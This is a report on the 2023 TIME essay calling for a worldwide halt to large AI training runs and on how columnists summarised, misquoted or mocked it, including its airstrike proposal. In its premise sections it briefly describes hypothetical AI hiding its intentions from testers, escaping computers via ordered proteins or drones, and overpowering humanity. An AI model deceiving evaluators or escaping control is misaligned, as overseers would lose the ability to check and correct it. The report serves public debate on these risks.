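# How opinion writers responded to the 2023 TIME essay calling for a shutdown of AI development

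## What the TIME essay argued and what it asked for

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Yudkowsky, a researcher who had spent two decades warning that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, asked governments for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest AI projects. He wrote that states should be ready to enforce the halt with an airstrike. In the following weeks, some opinion writers disputed his reasoning, while others wrote mainly about the airstrike. Writers quoted that part of the essay again in April 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

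Yudkowsky's essay is short and its tone is raw, but it makes an argument that can be separated into steps. The policy it proposes depends on those steps.

### March 2023

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the announcement, which Willison (2023) excerpted on his blog the same day, the company claimed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" but conceded that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations. OpenAI also published a 98-page technical report but, as IEEE Spectrum noted, left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Outsiders could see that GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor but had little information about why.

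The dispute that followed was about training runs, the computations on many specialized chips that produce AI models. Programmers write a fairly small program that adjusts billions of numbers until the output is right, rather than writing the model's behavior line by line. Those numbers are the model. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large linked group of them is called a GPU cluster. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. This is hard partly because nobody can just look at a model's numbers and see what its aims are.

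The pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was published on the same day as the essay. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,100 people had signed by the day of publication; the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the institute's founders. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, also signed, and his institute, Mila, announced it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories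 in open letter*. The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed the complaint that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. The organizers wrote that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. They also admitted that the measures they wanted would take longer than six months.

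Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. TIME's author page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as a decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any task. He founded MIRI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. In a New York Times profile that Currier (2025) quotes, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him. Yudkowsky explains in the essay that he respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but refused to sign because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to remove it.

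Yudkowsky recalled in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that TIME gave him one day to write the 2023 essay because it had to be topical. The short deadline probably explains why some steps in the argument below have so little support.

### The six premises

Yudkowsky predicted that if somebody built a machine much smarter than people under anything like the conditions of 2023, it would kill people. He did not predict that GPT-4 would kill anyone. His argument can be divided into six claims, which this report labels with letters.

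**(A) AI could pass human intelligence without a clear warning threshold.** Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can calculate in advance what happens at which level of ability, and that it "seems imaginable" that a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing. Because he called this only imaginable, A is the most modest of the six claims and the hardest to deny. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lends it some support. It reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. That is still much weaker than showing that superhuman intelligence could arrive without warning.

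**(B) By default, such a system would not do what we want or care about us.** Yudkowsky argued that an indifferent machine could kill people because it had another use for the atoms in their bodies. He wrote that caring "could in principle be imbued into an AI", but that nobody yet knows how. Beyond pointing to this ignorance, the essay gives almost no argument for B. It doesn't explain why not knowing how to instill care should lead to none at all, rather than a tolerable amount. Readers have to look elsewhere for that explanation, for instance in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

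**(C) It would not stay confined to computers.** Yudkowsky gave the example of laboratories that accept DNA sequences by email and produce the corresponding proteins to order. He argued that an AI with only an internet connection could use them to build artificial life forms, or could go straight to manufacturing at the molecular scale. He offered no evidence that this would work, but C requires only that an AI have some way to act outside computers, so refuting the protein example would not refute C. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he replaced the example with swarms of armed drones because they take less explaining.

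**(D) Humanity would lose such a conflict totally.** Yudkowsky supported D with comparisons to a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15, the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first, and Australopithecus fighting *Homo sapiens*. He told readers to picture an alien civilization that thinks millions of times faster than humans, rather than a bookish intellect that sends nasty emails. The comparisons illustrate what happens when the gap in ability is big enough, but they don't show that the gap would be that big or that raw intelligence turns into power over the physical world so readily. D depends more than the other premises on the reader already agreeing.

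**(E) There is no second try.** Engineers learn from bridges that fall down, but if D is true, the first serious failure kills the people who would have learned from it. E therefore mostly follows from D and adds little separate evidence. The natural objection is that engineers can practice on weaker systems. Yudkowsky later replied, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that some methods of control that work on weaker systems will fail on much stronger ones, and that a system clever enough to know when people are testing it can hide its intentions until it no longer needs to.

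**(F) Safety could take decades, and no lab has an adequate plan.** AI research took more than 60 years to reach the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman intelligence safe, meaning only that it does not kill everybody, might well take half as long. This is a rough analogy between two research efforts, not a forecast. He also wrote that OpenAI intended to have some future AI do the alignment work and that DeepMind, Google's lab, had no plan at all. OpenAI did say in the announcement Willison excerpted that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning GPT-4", but there "aligning" referred to factual accuracy and staying inside guardrails, a much smaller job. Yudkowsky's remark about plans is more out of date than his remark about decades. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more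 capable models, though most such efforts remain voluntary. Written plans now exist, so the open question in F is whether they are adequate.

Yudkowsky's stated confidence varies within the essay. Early on, he calls extinction the "most likely result" of building such a machine; near the end, he says everyone will die if we go ahead. The difference matters because his conclusion requires several premises to all be true. A reader who gives B, C and D 90 percent each, and treats them as independent, arrives at about 73 percent. That is well short of certainty but far above any risk that engineers accept for a road bridge, which was Yudkowsky's own comparison. He wrote that if the field were held to the rigor people demand of a bridge, all of it would have to close tomorrow. A critic who rejects his confidence as overblown therefore still has to say what lower probability would make the project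 acceptable.

Yudkowsky also made a separate moral point about consciousness. He said that the danger does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, but that nobody knows how to tell whether they are. He agreed that the systems of 2023 were probably imitating talk of self-awareness from their training data. But if GPT-5 turned out to be as large a step as GPT-4 had been, he thought people could no longer justify even that "probably", and might create minds that ought to have rights and not be owned. A columnist who finds machine consciousness absurd would dispute this point, but being right about it would not affect claims A to F.

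### What he asked governments to do

Yudkowsky addressed governments because he had given up on the laboratories stopping by themselves. Many researchers, he wrote, expect a catastrophe and carry on anyway, since others would continue if they quit. His demands, in the order in which he made them:

1. An indefinite and worldwide moratorium on new large training runs.
2. No exceptions, including for governments and militaries. He considered allowing AI that trains purely on problems in biology, without internet text and without learning to talk or plan, and said he would drop the idea at once if it complicated matters.
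3. The shutdown of all large GPU clusters, and a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The ceiling would come down over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.
4. Immediate agreements between countries, so that the forbidden work does not simply move abroad, and tracking of every GPU sold.
5. Enforcement, including against countries that stay out of the agreement.

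Two sentences on enforcement drew most of the attention. In the first, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence indicates that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The nuclear sentence comes in the next paragraph. He wanted diplomats to tell other states openly that "allied nuclear countries are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange", and he attached a condition: "if that's what it takes to reduce the risk of large AI training runs". The same sentence ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. (Yudkowsky wrote two days later that he meant the risk of retaliation by the other side, and not a nuclear first strike.)

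Parts of this overlap with the pause letter, whose signatories also wanted large pools of computing power to be tracked and governments to step in if persuasion failed. They did not say what a government should do to a country that refuses. The two positions have since moved closer on duration. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a further statement, which now has more than 134,000 signatures. Like the essay, it calls for a ban with no end date, in this case a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

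Yudkowsky did not present his proposals as politically likely. The essay includes an email from his partner about a child, Nina, who lost a tooth on the day GPT-4's test results came out. He wrote that a policy change on this scale would lead him and his partner to tell each other that "a miracle happened".

### How the policy depends on the premises

Yudkowsky left most of the links between the two halves of the essay implicit. They run roughly as follows:

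- If nobody can tell in advance which training run crosses the line (A), then a rule of "stop when it gets dangerous" comes too late, and the limit has to apply to every large run.
- If the system is indifferent to people, gets out and wins (B, C, D), then it kills people in every country, whoever built it. So the ban has to be worldwide and has to bind armies.
- If there is no second try (E), then fines and lawsuits after an accident are useless, and governments must act beforehand.
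- If safety takes decades (F), then six months is far too short, and the halt has to be indefinite.
- If a single violator is enough to kill everyone, then the signatories must be prepared to stop that violator by force, even one with nuclear weapons.

The last step in the argument compares two risks, and the comparison can be written as a formula, though Yudkowsky didn't write one. Let *p* be the probability that the outlawed training run kills everyone, *q* the probability that a strike on the data center sets off a nuclear war, and *f* the fraction of humanity that such a war would kill. If the strike stops the run and we count only present lives, the strike is expected to kill fewer people than the run when *q* × *f* is smaller than *p*. Yudkowsky put *p* close to 1, so the condition holds for almost any *q*. For someone who puts *p* at 1 percent, a 5 percent chance of a war that kills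 half of humanity already makes the strike the worse choice. The formula shows why the enforcement clause looks like common sense to people who accept the premises and monstrous to people who don't, and why arguing about the clause alone tends not to resolve the disagreement.

It also leaves out deterrence. Announcing such a strike in advance is meant to stop anyone from building the data center. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* largely elaborates on this point, explaining that Yudkowsky wants force that everyone can predict and therefore avoid.

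A critic can dispute the argument at several steps. If B is wrong, the whole argument fails. If only F is wrong, so that six months or a few years of work would be enough, something like the pause letter is the right response. A critic who rejects E can argue for ordinary regulation, which improves after each accident. One who rejects A can still support a halt that begins when an agreed danger sign appears.

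A critic can also accept all six and attack the policy, which rests on assumptions of its own. One is that dangerous AI requires a great deal of computing power, since otherwise a limit on training runs would miss it. The essay concedes that this may become less true every year by calling for the ceiling to fall over time. The policy also assumes that intelligence services can find a GPU cluster and that the major powers, including China, will agree to the limits. The essay offers almost no argument for any of these assumptions, and I would count an objection to them as a real answer to it.

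### Whose reactions count

In this report, "opinion writers" are people who published a considered judgment of the essay under their own name or an editorial board's. They are newspaper and magazine columnists, editorial writers, guest essayists, and writers of opinion newsletters with a regular readership. The report leaves out news stories and research papers, except where an opinion writer relied on them.

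Much of the loudest reaction came from outside opinion columns. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a thread on the technology news site Slashdot, opened the day the essay appeared and drew 352 comments. On Twitter, people argued so fiercely about the essay's sentences on airstrikes and nuclear war that Yudkowsky posted clarifications there on 30 and 31 March. Within days, a reporter had raised the essay at a White House press briefing. Columnists read Twitter, and some of what they printed had started there. But a columnist has several hundred words and usually an editor, so it is fair to expect a column, unlike a tweet, to identify at least one of the essay's premises and give a reason for thinking it false.

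## How the airstrike sentence was shortened and misreported

In the spring of 2023, the TIME essay was behind a paywall in some countries, and several news sites ran short summaries of it. Most of these were news stories rather than opinion pieces, but a columnist in a hurry could have read one instead of the essay.

Of the four reports compared here, VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was the harshest. Futurism, a technology news site, was half sympathetic. Data Center Dynamics covered the essay for the data center industry. At Business Insider, Bhaimiya's *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology for over 20 years* was mostly about the ban itself.

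All four writers quoted the airstrike sentence word for word, but they cut relevant text around it and paraphrased the proposal inaccurately.

### The sentence and four retellings

The airstrike sentence in TIME's published text begins with the condition that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster. Yudkowsky calls for that agreement two sentences earlier. A reader who sees only the sentence's closing words doesn't learn who would carry out the airstrike or what would prompt it.

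Omitting the word "rogue" also makes Yudkowsky seem to want to bomb data centers in general, including Google's and Microsoft's. The word seems to imply that a data center's owner has broken a rule, although a country outside the agreement never accepted the rule.

| Publication | Words used for the proposal | Kept | Dropped or changed | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
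| TIME (the essay) | "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | | | Allied states should be ready to bomb a GPU cluster in a country that stays out of their ban |
| VICE | "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology" | Both the airstrike and the nuclear sentence, quoted in full, with the agreements | In the paraphrase: the agreement, "rogue" and the condition. Large training runs become AI research in general | Yudkowsky wants nuclear threats against any country that does AI research |
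| Futurism | "by any means necessary" | The condition and "rogue", in quotation | The request for international agreements; the nuclear sentence | Anyone who defies a ban should expect bombs, and it is unclear whose ban it is |
| Data Center Dynamics | "prepared to blow up rogue data centers" | The whole airstrike passage, with the agreements | In the paraphrase: the agreement and the condition. Everywhere: the nuclear sentence | Bombing is the last resort behind a treaty, and nuclear war doesn't come into it |
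| Bhaimiya | a ban that is "indefinite and worldwide" | The condition and "rogue", in quotation | Any explanation of "the agreement"; the nuclear sentence | Somebody should enforce a worldwide ban with airstrikes |

VICE's headline is easier to defend than the article under it. Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI to kill everyone, so his ranking of the two disasters implies that he would prefer nuclear war. But the headline leaves out that he was comparing nuclear war with everyone's death, so a reader who takes "advanced AI" to mean the next version of ChatGPT will think he is insane.

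The phrase about threatening to nuke countries has no basis in the essay. VICE had the text, since its article quotes both sentences a few paragraphs later, but the writer then repeated that nuclear threats were "on the table". Haste seems a more likely explanation than malice. VICE also reported that Yudkowsky wanted a limit on "power draw", which means electricity, but he had written about computing power.

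VICE's writer also argued that an attack by the United States or China on the other would start a war. Both countries have nuclear weapons, the writer noted, and the Pentagon, which had just shot down a Chinese balloon, would not ignore an airstrike on a data center in San Antonio. This is a serious objection to the policy whatever kind of bomb is used. But it assumes that the two countries have failed to agree, and the essay calls for American diplomacy to bring China into an agreement. VICE also called the wider war inevitable and treated the AI danger as something Yudkowsky had made up. In the formula from the previous section, that sets *q* close to 1 and *p* close to 0, and nobody would support the strike with those values.

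Futurism left out the treaty in a different way. The writer quoted the demands up to the words about governments and militaries, skipped the sentences on multinational agreements and tracking GPUs, and resumed at the airstrike. The writer joined the two passages by saying that there should be severe consequences if "anyone" violated "these future anti-AI sanctions". Yudkowsky had written about a country, but "anyone" could also mean a company or an individual. Futurism also replaced the essay's semicolon with a full stop, so the call to destroy a data center stands as its own sentence. The phrase "by any means necessary" would cover sabotage by private citizens, which the essay never proposes. The article was not hostile to Yudkowsky, though, and ends by suggesting that his view "may be worth a listen".

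Data Center Dynamics and Bhaimiya were more careful about the airstrike, but they and Futurism all left out the nuclear sentence. Their readers would have thought the plan less dangerous than Yudkowsky had made it sound. The fourth account exaggerated the nuclear element.

Later summaries made the proposal sound either harsher or milder than it was. Mike Solana's paraphrase in Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", makes the target the country instead of the data center. Later in 2023, Henshall wrote in TIME about agreements under which governments could destroy a data center "in the case of violations". Yudkowsky was writing about a country that had never joined the agreement, but "violations" suggests one that joined and then broke it. The mistake is understandable, because the airstrike sentence itself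 refers to "the moratorium being violated", as if a country outside the agreement could violate it.

### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Yudkowsky posted two clarifications on Twitter, the first about the dispute over the phrase "call for violence" and the second about nuclear weapons. A later copy of the TIME essay includes both as addenda.

Yudkowsky wrote on 31 March that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign the agreement. He argued that if a country outside the agreement is building a data center that might kill everyone on Earth, other countries should be willing to destroy it first with conventional weapons. They should be willing to do so, he wrote, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first "continues to make sense to me".

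The claim that Yudkowsky urged nuclear strikes is false. He wrote of being "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange", which means accepting that a policy could lead to a nuclear exchange, not asking for one.

He was less convincing about how the misreading arose. He hoped that a plain reading would make his meaning clear to anyone who hadn't been lied to about it beforehand. But the essay contains neither the word "conventional" nor any statement about first use. The nuclear sentence directly follows the paragraph about bombing a data center, and it ranks preventing a full nuclear exchange below preventing AI extinction. Even some sympathetic readers on internet forums seem to have misread it unprompted. An exchange also requires both sides to fire, and his clarification that the allies would not fire first doesn't settle what they would do after a nuclear attack on one of them.

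Two anonymous Twitter users had a short version of this argument on 2 April, in fact-checking notes they proposed for other people's tweets, which are stored on the website Birdwatch Archive (2023). One wrote that Yudkowsky wanted treaties and "does not call for nuclear strikes". This user also described the essay as an attack on research by Facebook and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, though the essay mentions neither. The other user conceded that the word was "airstrike" but called the correction unnecessary, arguing that most countries with that much computing power have nuclear weapons, so an attack would probably provoke a nuclear war. Neither note got beyond the status "needs more ratings".

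The second user's objection is better than VICE's paraphrase because it addresses what the policy might cause and doesn't attribute to Yudkowsky anything he didn't say. But its factual claim is shaky. Japan, Germany and South Korea could all build large clusters, and none has nuclear weapons. A strike on a country like these would be an act of war, but there would be no obvious nuclear response unless a nuclear-armed ally defended it.

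### Why he wanted the threat made in public

Yudkowsky thought that announcing in advance what would trigger a strike would make war less likely. In his example, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster could wipe out humanity, and Russia starts to build one. The allies will bomb the cluster even if they are certain that Russia will answer with nuclear weapons. If the Russian government doesn't know this, it may go ahead, believing that its own threat protects it. Then the allies strike, Russia retaliates, and a war begins that neither side expected. If the allies have declared their intention well in advance, Russia can decide not to build the cluster.

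He added that this would hold even if the cluster were harmless. The allies would act on what they believed, so everyone is better off if Russia knows what they believe. This is a good reply to critics who found it reckless to mention war at all. Somebody who thinks the theory of AI extinction is nonsense can still agree that a government that intends to bomb something should say so beforehand.

Yudkowsky wrote that both world wars started because of a lack of clarity about what would trigger war, which oversimplifies the second. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Hitler still invaded that September. A threat deters only a government that believes it, and a threat to risk nuclear war over a data center would be hard to believe unless the countries making it had visibly accepted Yudkowsky's premises.

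A public threat of this kind also needs a numerical limit, so that the other government knows where the line is. The essay gives no size for a forbidden cluster or training run. At one point the trigger is simply "a GPU cluster", which would include thousands of ordinary clusters used for weather forecasting and by film studios and universities. Two days later, Yudkowsky described the trigger as a data center "that might kill everyone on Earth". That wording is narrower and more reasonable, but the two sides would be arguing about whether a data center might kill everyone.

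### Changes to the text

The airstrike and nuclear sentences are identical in passages that a forum user copied out on the evening of publication and in the later copy with the addenda, so the dispute over quotations does not come from the author revising his text. The one difference nearby is that the forum user's excerpt has "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries", while the later copy has "No exceptions for governments and militaries". VICE, Futurism and Data Center Dynamics all quoted the shorter form, so TIME probably trimmed the sentence very early, without changing its meaning. Data Center Dynamics and Bhaimiya also printed "data center" as two words, presumably because of house style.

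Yudkowsky published the clarifications on Twitter, and other sites then copied them below the essay. A columnist who read the whole essay on TIME's own page in April would still have found nothing about conventional weapons or first use.

### A country outside the agreement

Defenders of the essay often described it as a proposal for a treaty with ordinary enforcement. Yudkowsky did so himself on 30 March, when he complained that critics had quoted his "call for law and treaty" in a way that made it sound like something worse. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force and that it isn't scandalous to say so openly.

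This defense is accurate but incomplete. It corrects Futurism's version well, but treaties bind only the countries that join them, and the airstrike sentence is about a country that has not joined. Using force against that country isn't treaty enforcement in the usual sense, because the country has broken no promise. The members would be imposing their rule on an outsider.

Yudkowsky conceded most of this a day later, in the last part of his clarifications. He did not dispute the critics' point that agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bind only their signatories, and he wrote that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory. He cited one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, and argued that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

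Israel's bombing of Osirak shows that a state can destroy a single dangerous facility without starting a general war, which counts against VICE's "inevitably". But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is weak evidence about a strike on Russia. It also doesn't support the idea of lawful enforcement. Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, attacked a country that had, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

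Yudkowsky didn't discuss one legal route to an airstrike. The UN Security Council can authorize force against a state whether or not it has signed a particular treaty. If all five permanent members wanted the ban, they could allow a strike on a smaller country that hadn't joined. This wouldn't work in his own example, because Russia is a permanent member and would veto the resolution.

His actual reason for including non-signatories was necessity. He wrote that the plan would not be viable if every country had to sign voluntarily, since one refusal would wreck it. A coalition willing to act against a non-signatory might still save itself. This follows from the essay's premises, but it is an argument from self-defense, so its strength depends on how likely the data center is to kill the people who want to bomb it. A critic who doubts that danger can fairly describe the plan as a threat of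 aggressive war, and calling it treaty enforcement doesn't answer that objection.

### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and parts of the new version seem intended to fix problems in the old one. The essay left its limit on computing power vague, while the book suggests that an international authority monitor any collection of chips more powerful than about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. A government can tell whether it is above that threshold, but the threshold is so low that inspectors would have to worry about a machine in somebody's garage, which is far harder to find than a data center with its own power supply.

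The authors also give an example of how a conflict would escalate. The major powers have accepted the danger, but another country with nuclear weapons considers it nonsense and starts building a large data center. The authors say the other powers should first tell that country that the project frightens them and ask it to stop. If it refuses, they should warn that they will destroy the data center by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, and then do so even under a nuclear threat. This time the text includes the word "conventional", but the country still hasn't signed any agreement.

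## Ridicule of the essay and its author

The people who mocked the essay in its first days mostly ridiculed its prediction that everyone will die and ignored what it said about airstrikes. Laughing at a prediction implies that it is too unlikely to need an answer. Comparing it to science fiction or a cult implies that believers got the idea from films or from each other, and mocking Yudkowsky's judgment implies that his confidence is not evidence of the danger. Any of these claims could be true, but the jokes give no reason to believe them.

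### Laughter at the White House

Peter Doocy, a Fox News correspondent, raised the essay at the White House on 30 March, the day after TIME published it. The mood was already light. The previous reporter had asked about baseball, saying it was "not a life-or-death question", and Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, had laughed and agreed.

The official transcript is the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Doocy first raised the pause letter and asked whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October, and to "a comprehensive process". Doocy then said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you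 agree that does not sound good?" The transcript marks laughter here, then a laugh from Jean-Pierre, who told him, "Your delivery, Peter, is quite — it's quite something."

Doocy asked again, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre answered, "All I can say is that there's a comprehensive process in place." She mentioned the blueprint again and added, "We have seen the letter." When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was "taking this very seriously" but soon remarked again on how dramatic he had been. "Thank you for the drama," she said, and moved on. The next reporter wanted to ask about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just arrested, and apologized for "a little more serious topic."

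Apart from her joke, Jean-Pierre's reply amounted to saying that a process exists. She did not call the prediction false, and she answered a question about the essay by mentioning the letter, whose signatories wanted much less. It would be unfair to read the exchange as contempt for Yudkowsky, because Doocy had phrased his question as a punch line, the room laughed before she spoke, and her joke was about Doocy's delivery. Doocy also confused matters by asking about self-awareness, since Yudkowsky had explicitly separated consciousness from the danger.

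Some coverage presented the exchange as comic. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* described questions about a "looming robot apocalypse" and gave the wrong day for the briefing. In Britain, The Independent put the laugh in the headline of Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks...* (2023), though the subheading mentioned concerned AI experts. *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, from Doocy's employer, Fox News, was more informative and quoted the passage in which Yudkowsky denies that he means only a "remote chance".

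Yudkowsky's sympathizers thought the meaning of the scene was obvious. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter in the thread *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* compared it to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film in which politicians and television hosts joke about a comet that is about to hit the Earth. The comparison assumes that Yudkowsky was right, which is the point in dispute, since the film's astronomers have calculated the comet's path and he had only an argument with gaps in it. Still, the reporters would have laughed at Doocy's line whether or not the prediction was true.

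Two months later, another reporter asked a similar question, just after the Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) for 31 May, the reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby replied, "There is promise, and there's peril," and said the administration was taking it "extremely seriously". The transcript marks no laughter, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz immediately noted in *AI #14* that this time "no one laughed".

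Unlike the first reporter, the second asked the question seriously, and the statement contained no demands that anyone could find outlandish. It also described extinction as a risk, while Yudkowsky had called it the likely result. But nobody had settled any of the six premises in those two months. The signatures had probably made the subject respectable, which is a reason not to treat the laughter in March as evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong.

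### Skynet, cults and a children's book

The historian Niall Ferguson quoted two early reactions in a Bloomberg column that BusinessWorld reprinted as *The aliens have landed, and we created them*. One came from Matt Parlmer, founder of the machine-tool firm GenFab, who wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "and the other hardline anti-AI cultists" were "out of their depth", both technically and emotionally. "Many things are coming, Skynet is not one of them," he added, referring to the military computer in *The Terminator* (1984) that attacks humanity with nuclear weapons.

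The word "cultists" could be shorthand for a decent argument, though Parlmer didn't make it. If people believe in AI extinction out of loyalty to a leader, the number of believers is poor evidence that they are right, and Yudkowsky did appeal to numbers when he wrote that many researchers expected the same outcome. The argument has some merit, because Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, began to take superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak, as Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. Legg's worry is therefore not independent of Yudkowsky's. But the argument would show only that the number of believers is unreliable evidence, and critics would still have to answer Yudkowsky's premises.

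His charge of technical ignorance has the same weakness, since the words Ferguson quotes don't identify a technical mistake. "Skynet" also misdescribes the essay, because the film's computer attacks people out of a belief that they are enemies, while premise B is about a machine that has no feelings about people.

Parlmer made one real argument, which was that shutting down AI research would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay would lose 60 million lives, or roughly 0.75 percent of a world population of 8 billion. Even counting only people alive now, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Somebody who puts the whole danger at one in a thousand should therefore side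 with Parlmer, even if AI would prevent only a fraction of deaths. For Yudkowsky, who thought extinction the likely result, the medical benefits are far too small to justify the risk. He had thought about them, since the one exception he considered was for AI trained only on biology.

The other reaction was from Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, who told his staff that he had used GPT-4 and the image generator Dall-E to make a children's book for his nine-year-old's birthday, about a World Cup between stuffed animals. "The bears won and he loved it," he wrote. Ferguson presents this as agreement that Yudkowsky "and other Luddites" were overstating the risks, but Thompson doesn't mention Yudkowsky in the quoted words and seems more to be encouraging colleagues to try a new tool.

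The birthday book doesn't answer the essay, because Yudkowsky never said that GPT-4 was dangerous. Thompson's next remark to the staff, "We'll make cool stuff and we'll learn while we do it," comes closer because it contradicts premise E, that learning by doing will be impossible once a system is strong enough. But Thompson gave no reason to expect that the lessons of a picture book would carry over to such a system.

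One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread sent the essay to four friends who didn't work on AI or belong to the movement, which gives some indication of whether it sounded like a cult pamphlet to ordinary readers. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but was willing to trust the experts and favored slowing AI development drastically. The second found the essay "overwrought" and complained of missing links in the argument, but thought safeguards made sense. Four friends of one forum member aren't a representative sample, but the first identified the gap in premise B, which Parlmer had not done.

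### Cowen on Yudkowsky's intelligence

Tyler Cowen, an economist and Bloomberg columnist, reportedly took the essay's bluntness as a sign that its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was not so intelligent, and wanted people to rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. This account comes from a summary written that week by a Yudkowsky sympathizer, who disagreed with Cowen and may have made him sound harsher than he was.

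As an insult, the remark has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since clever people often write tactless essays. It could also be an argument against premise D. If a very intelligent man can't get the public to do what he wants, perhaps intelligence gives its owner less power than he thinks. That's a fair question to ask Yudkowsky, because he took the link between intelligence and power for granted. But the differences in intelligence between people are small next to the gap he was writing about, so his failures of persuasion are weak evidence about how much power a far more intelligent machine would have.

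The sympathizer also replied that if high intelligence means hiding what you really think, we should expect highly intelligent AI systems to hide their real goals.

In a column that Ferguson quotes, Cowen argued without mockery. He asked what we would have learned by suspending social media for six months in 2006, when its effects were hardly obvious, and who could promise that Chinese companies would join an American pause. These are good objections to the pause letter, but they barely apply to the essay, because Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite halt that included China.

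Cowen wrote separately about existential risk from AI, and his critics commented on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky co-founded. One commenter asked why Cowen didn't "actually address the fundamentals" of the case for doom. The same commenter admitted that people worried about AI had failed to express their arguments in terms outsiders could understand, which seems true of the TIME essay.

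Other writers mocked Yudkowsky's certainty or his motives. In a Pirate Wires column mainly about violence, Mike Solana called the essay a "wildly successful piece of memetic warfare." *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, in Skeptic magazine, quotes the claim that extinction is "the obvious thing that would happen" and asks, "How obvious is our coming collapse?" The irony is fair, since even a likely outcome needn't be obvious.

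### The same jokes in 2025

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book had more space than Doocy or Parlmer, and some used it for further ridicule. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the British political weekly the New Statesman, Watkins (2025) denies that Yudkowsky is "a serious person" and calls the rationalists, the movement that grew up around LessWrong, "an often racist cult". He gives the exact length of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, 661,619 words. He also says the book contains "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time", although Yudkowsky did not call for nuclear strikes in the essay and the book does discuss conventional ones.

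Watkins mainly argues that Yudkowsky is really writing about his fear of death. He quotes the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for his brother Yehuda, who died in 2004 at 19, and calls it moving. This may well explain why Yudkowsky cares so much. But Watkins concedes that he "can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all", which is the book's question.

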